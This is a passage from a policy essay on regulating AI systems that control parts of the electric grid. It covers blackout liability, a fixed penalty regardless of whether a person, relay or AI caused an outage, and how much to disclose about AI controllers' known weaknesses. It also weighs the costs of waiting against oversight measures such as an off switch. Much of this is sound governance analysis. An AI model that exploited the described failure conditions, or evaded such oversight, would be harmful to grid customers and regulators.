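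Courts often do little to close this gap. Con Edison was grossly negligent in the 1977 blackout, but New York's highest court ruled in 1985 that it was not liable to a tenant who fell on dark stairs, because his landlord had the contract for the building's common areas. In 2023, the Texas Supreme Court ruled that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which protects it from most lawsuits, including those over the blackouts of February 2021. One argument for such limits is that unlimited claims after a large blackout could bankrupt a company that has to keep running, and its customers would probably pay for the rescue.

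A fixed penalty paid by shareholders, not through customers' bills, would be more predictable. At 5% of customers' losses, it would be $2 million in this example, ten times the lost sales. It should apply whether a person, a relay or an AI system caused the outage, because companies would otherwise argue about the cause. Near misses should carry no penalty, because companies would stop reporting them if they did. A licensed company should still pay the penalty, since it knows more about its system than the regulator does.

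### Disclosure and secrecy

RAND recommends that regulators require power companies to report any use of AI in the electric system, and that companies be open about their plans. Neighbouring grid operators need this information to plan, and customers bear most of the cost of a failure. But a list of the conditions under which a controller fails would also help someone trying to cause a blackout.

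Secrecy can also protect companies from embarrassment. In 2020, the staffs of FERC and NERC decided to end the practice of publishing redacted filings about violations of the cyber security standards and to withhold the filings entirely. This removed clues for attackers, but it also prevents customers from telling whether their utility keeps breaking the rules.

For AI control, the public could see each system's function, delegation level, supplier and number of incidents, along with a summary of the safety case. An attacker could not use this information to work out which meter to falsify. Regulators, assessors and affected neighbours would also receive the test scenarios, known weaknesses and network data, under a duty of confidentiality. Details of a weakness could become public once the operator has fixed it and other users of the model have had time to do the same.

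### Waiting, and the cost of waiting

Grid operators have good reasons to wait before giving AI more authority. Evidence about rare failures builds up slowly, and waiting a year lets others find faults first. A company that has cut its staff and rebuilt its procedures around AI will find it hard to go back.

Delaying the use of AI can also mean losing its benefits. Researchers at RAND modelled a bitterly cold week in Europe and found that AI which adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves, which could prevent a blackout, and cut average costs by about 10%. AI that shifts demand to cheaper hours also improved reserves but hardly changed prices, while automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing. The largest benefit came from controlling customers' equipment, so this result does not justify letting AI switch transmission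 lines.

Whether to delay giving AI control of a grid function depends partly on how much its worst mistake there would cost. Suppose an AI system would save $5 million a year. If its worst mistake would cost $40 million, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of that mistake by at least 12.5 percentage points. If the mistake could cost $4 billion, the low end of the official estimates for the United States in the 2003 blackout, a reduction of 0.125 percentage points is enough. Any blackouts the AI would prevent count against waiting, so a regulator should ask for evidence of those too.

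Delaying the rules is harder to justify than delaying the use of AI. The trip in Northern Virginia happened two years after the first large event of its kind, while the standards were still in draft. Early rules may be wrong, but an inventory, incident reports and a working off switch would be useful with almost any kind of AI. Regulators could require them before the first learned controller commands a transmission grid.
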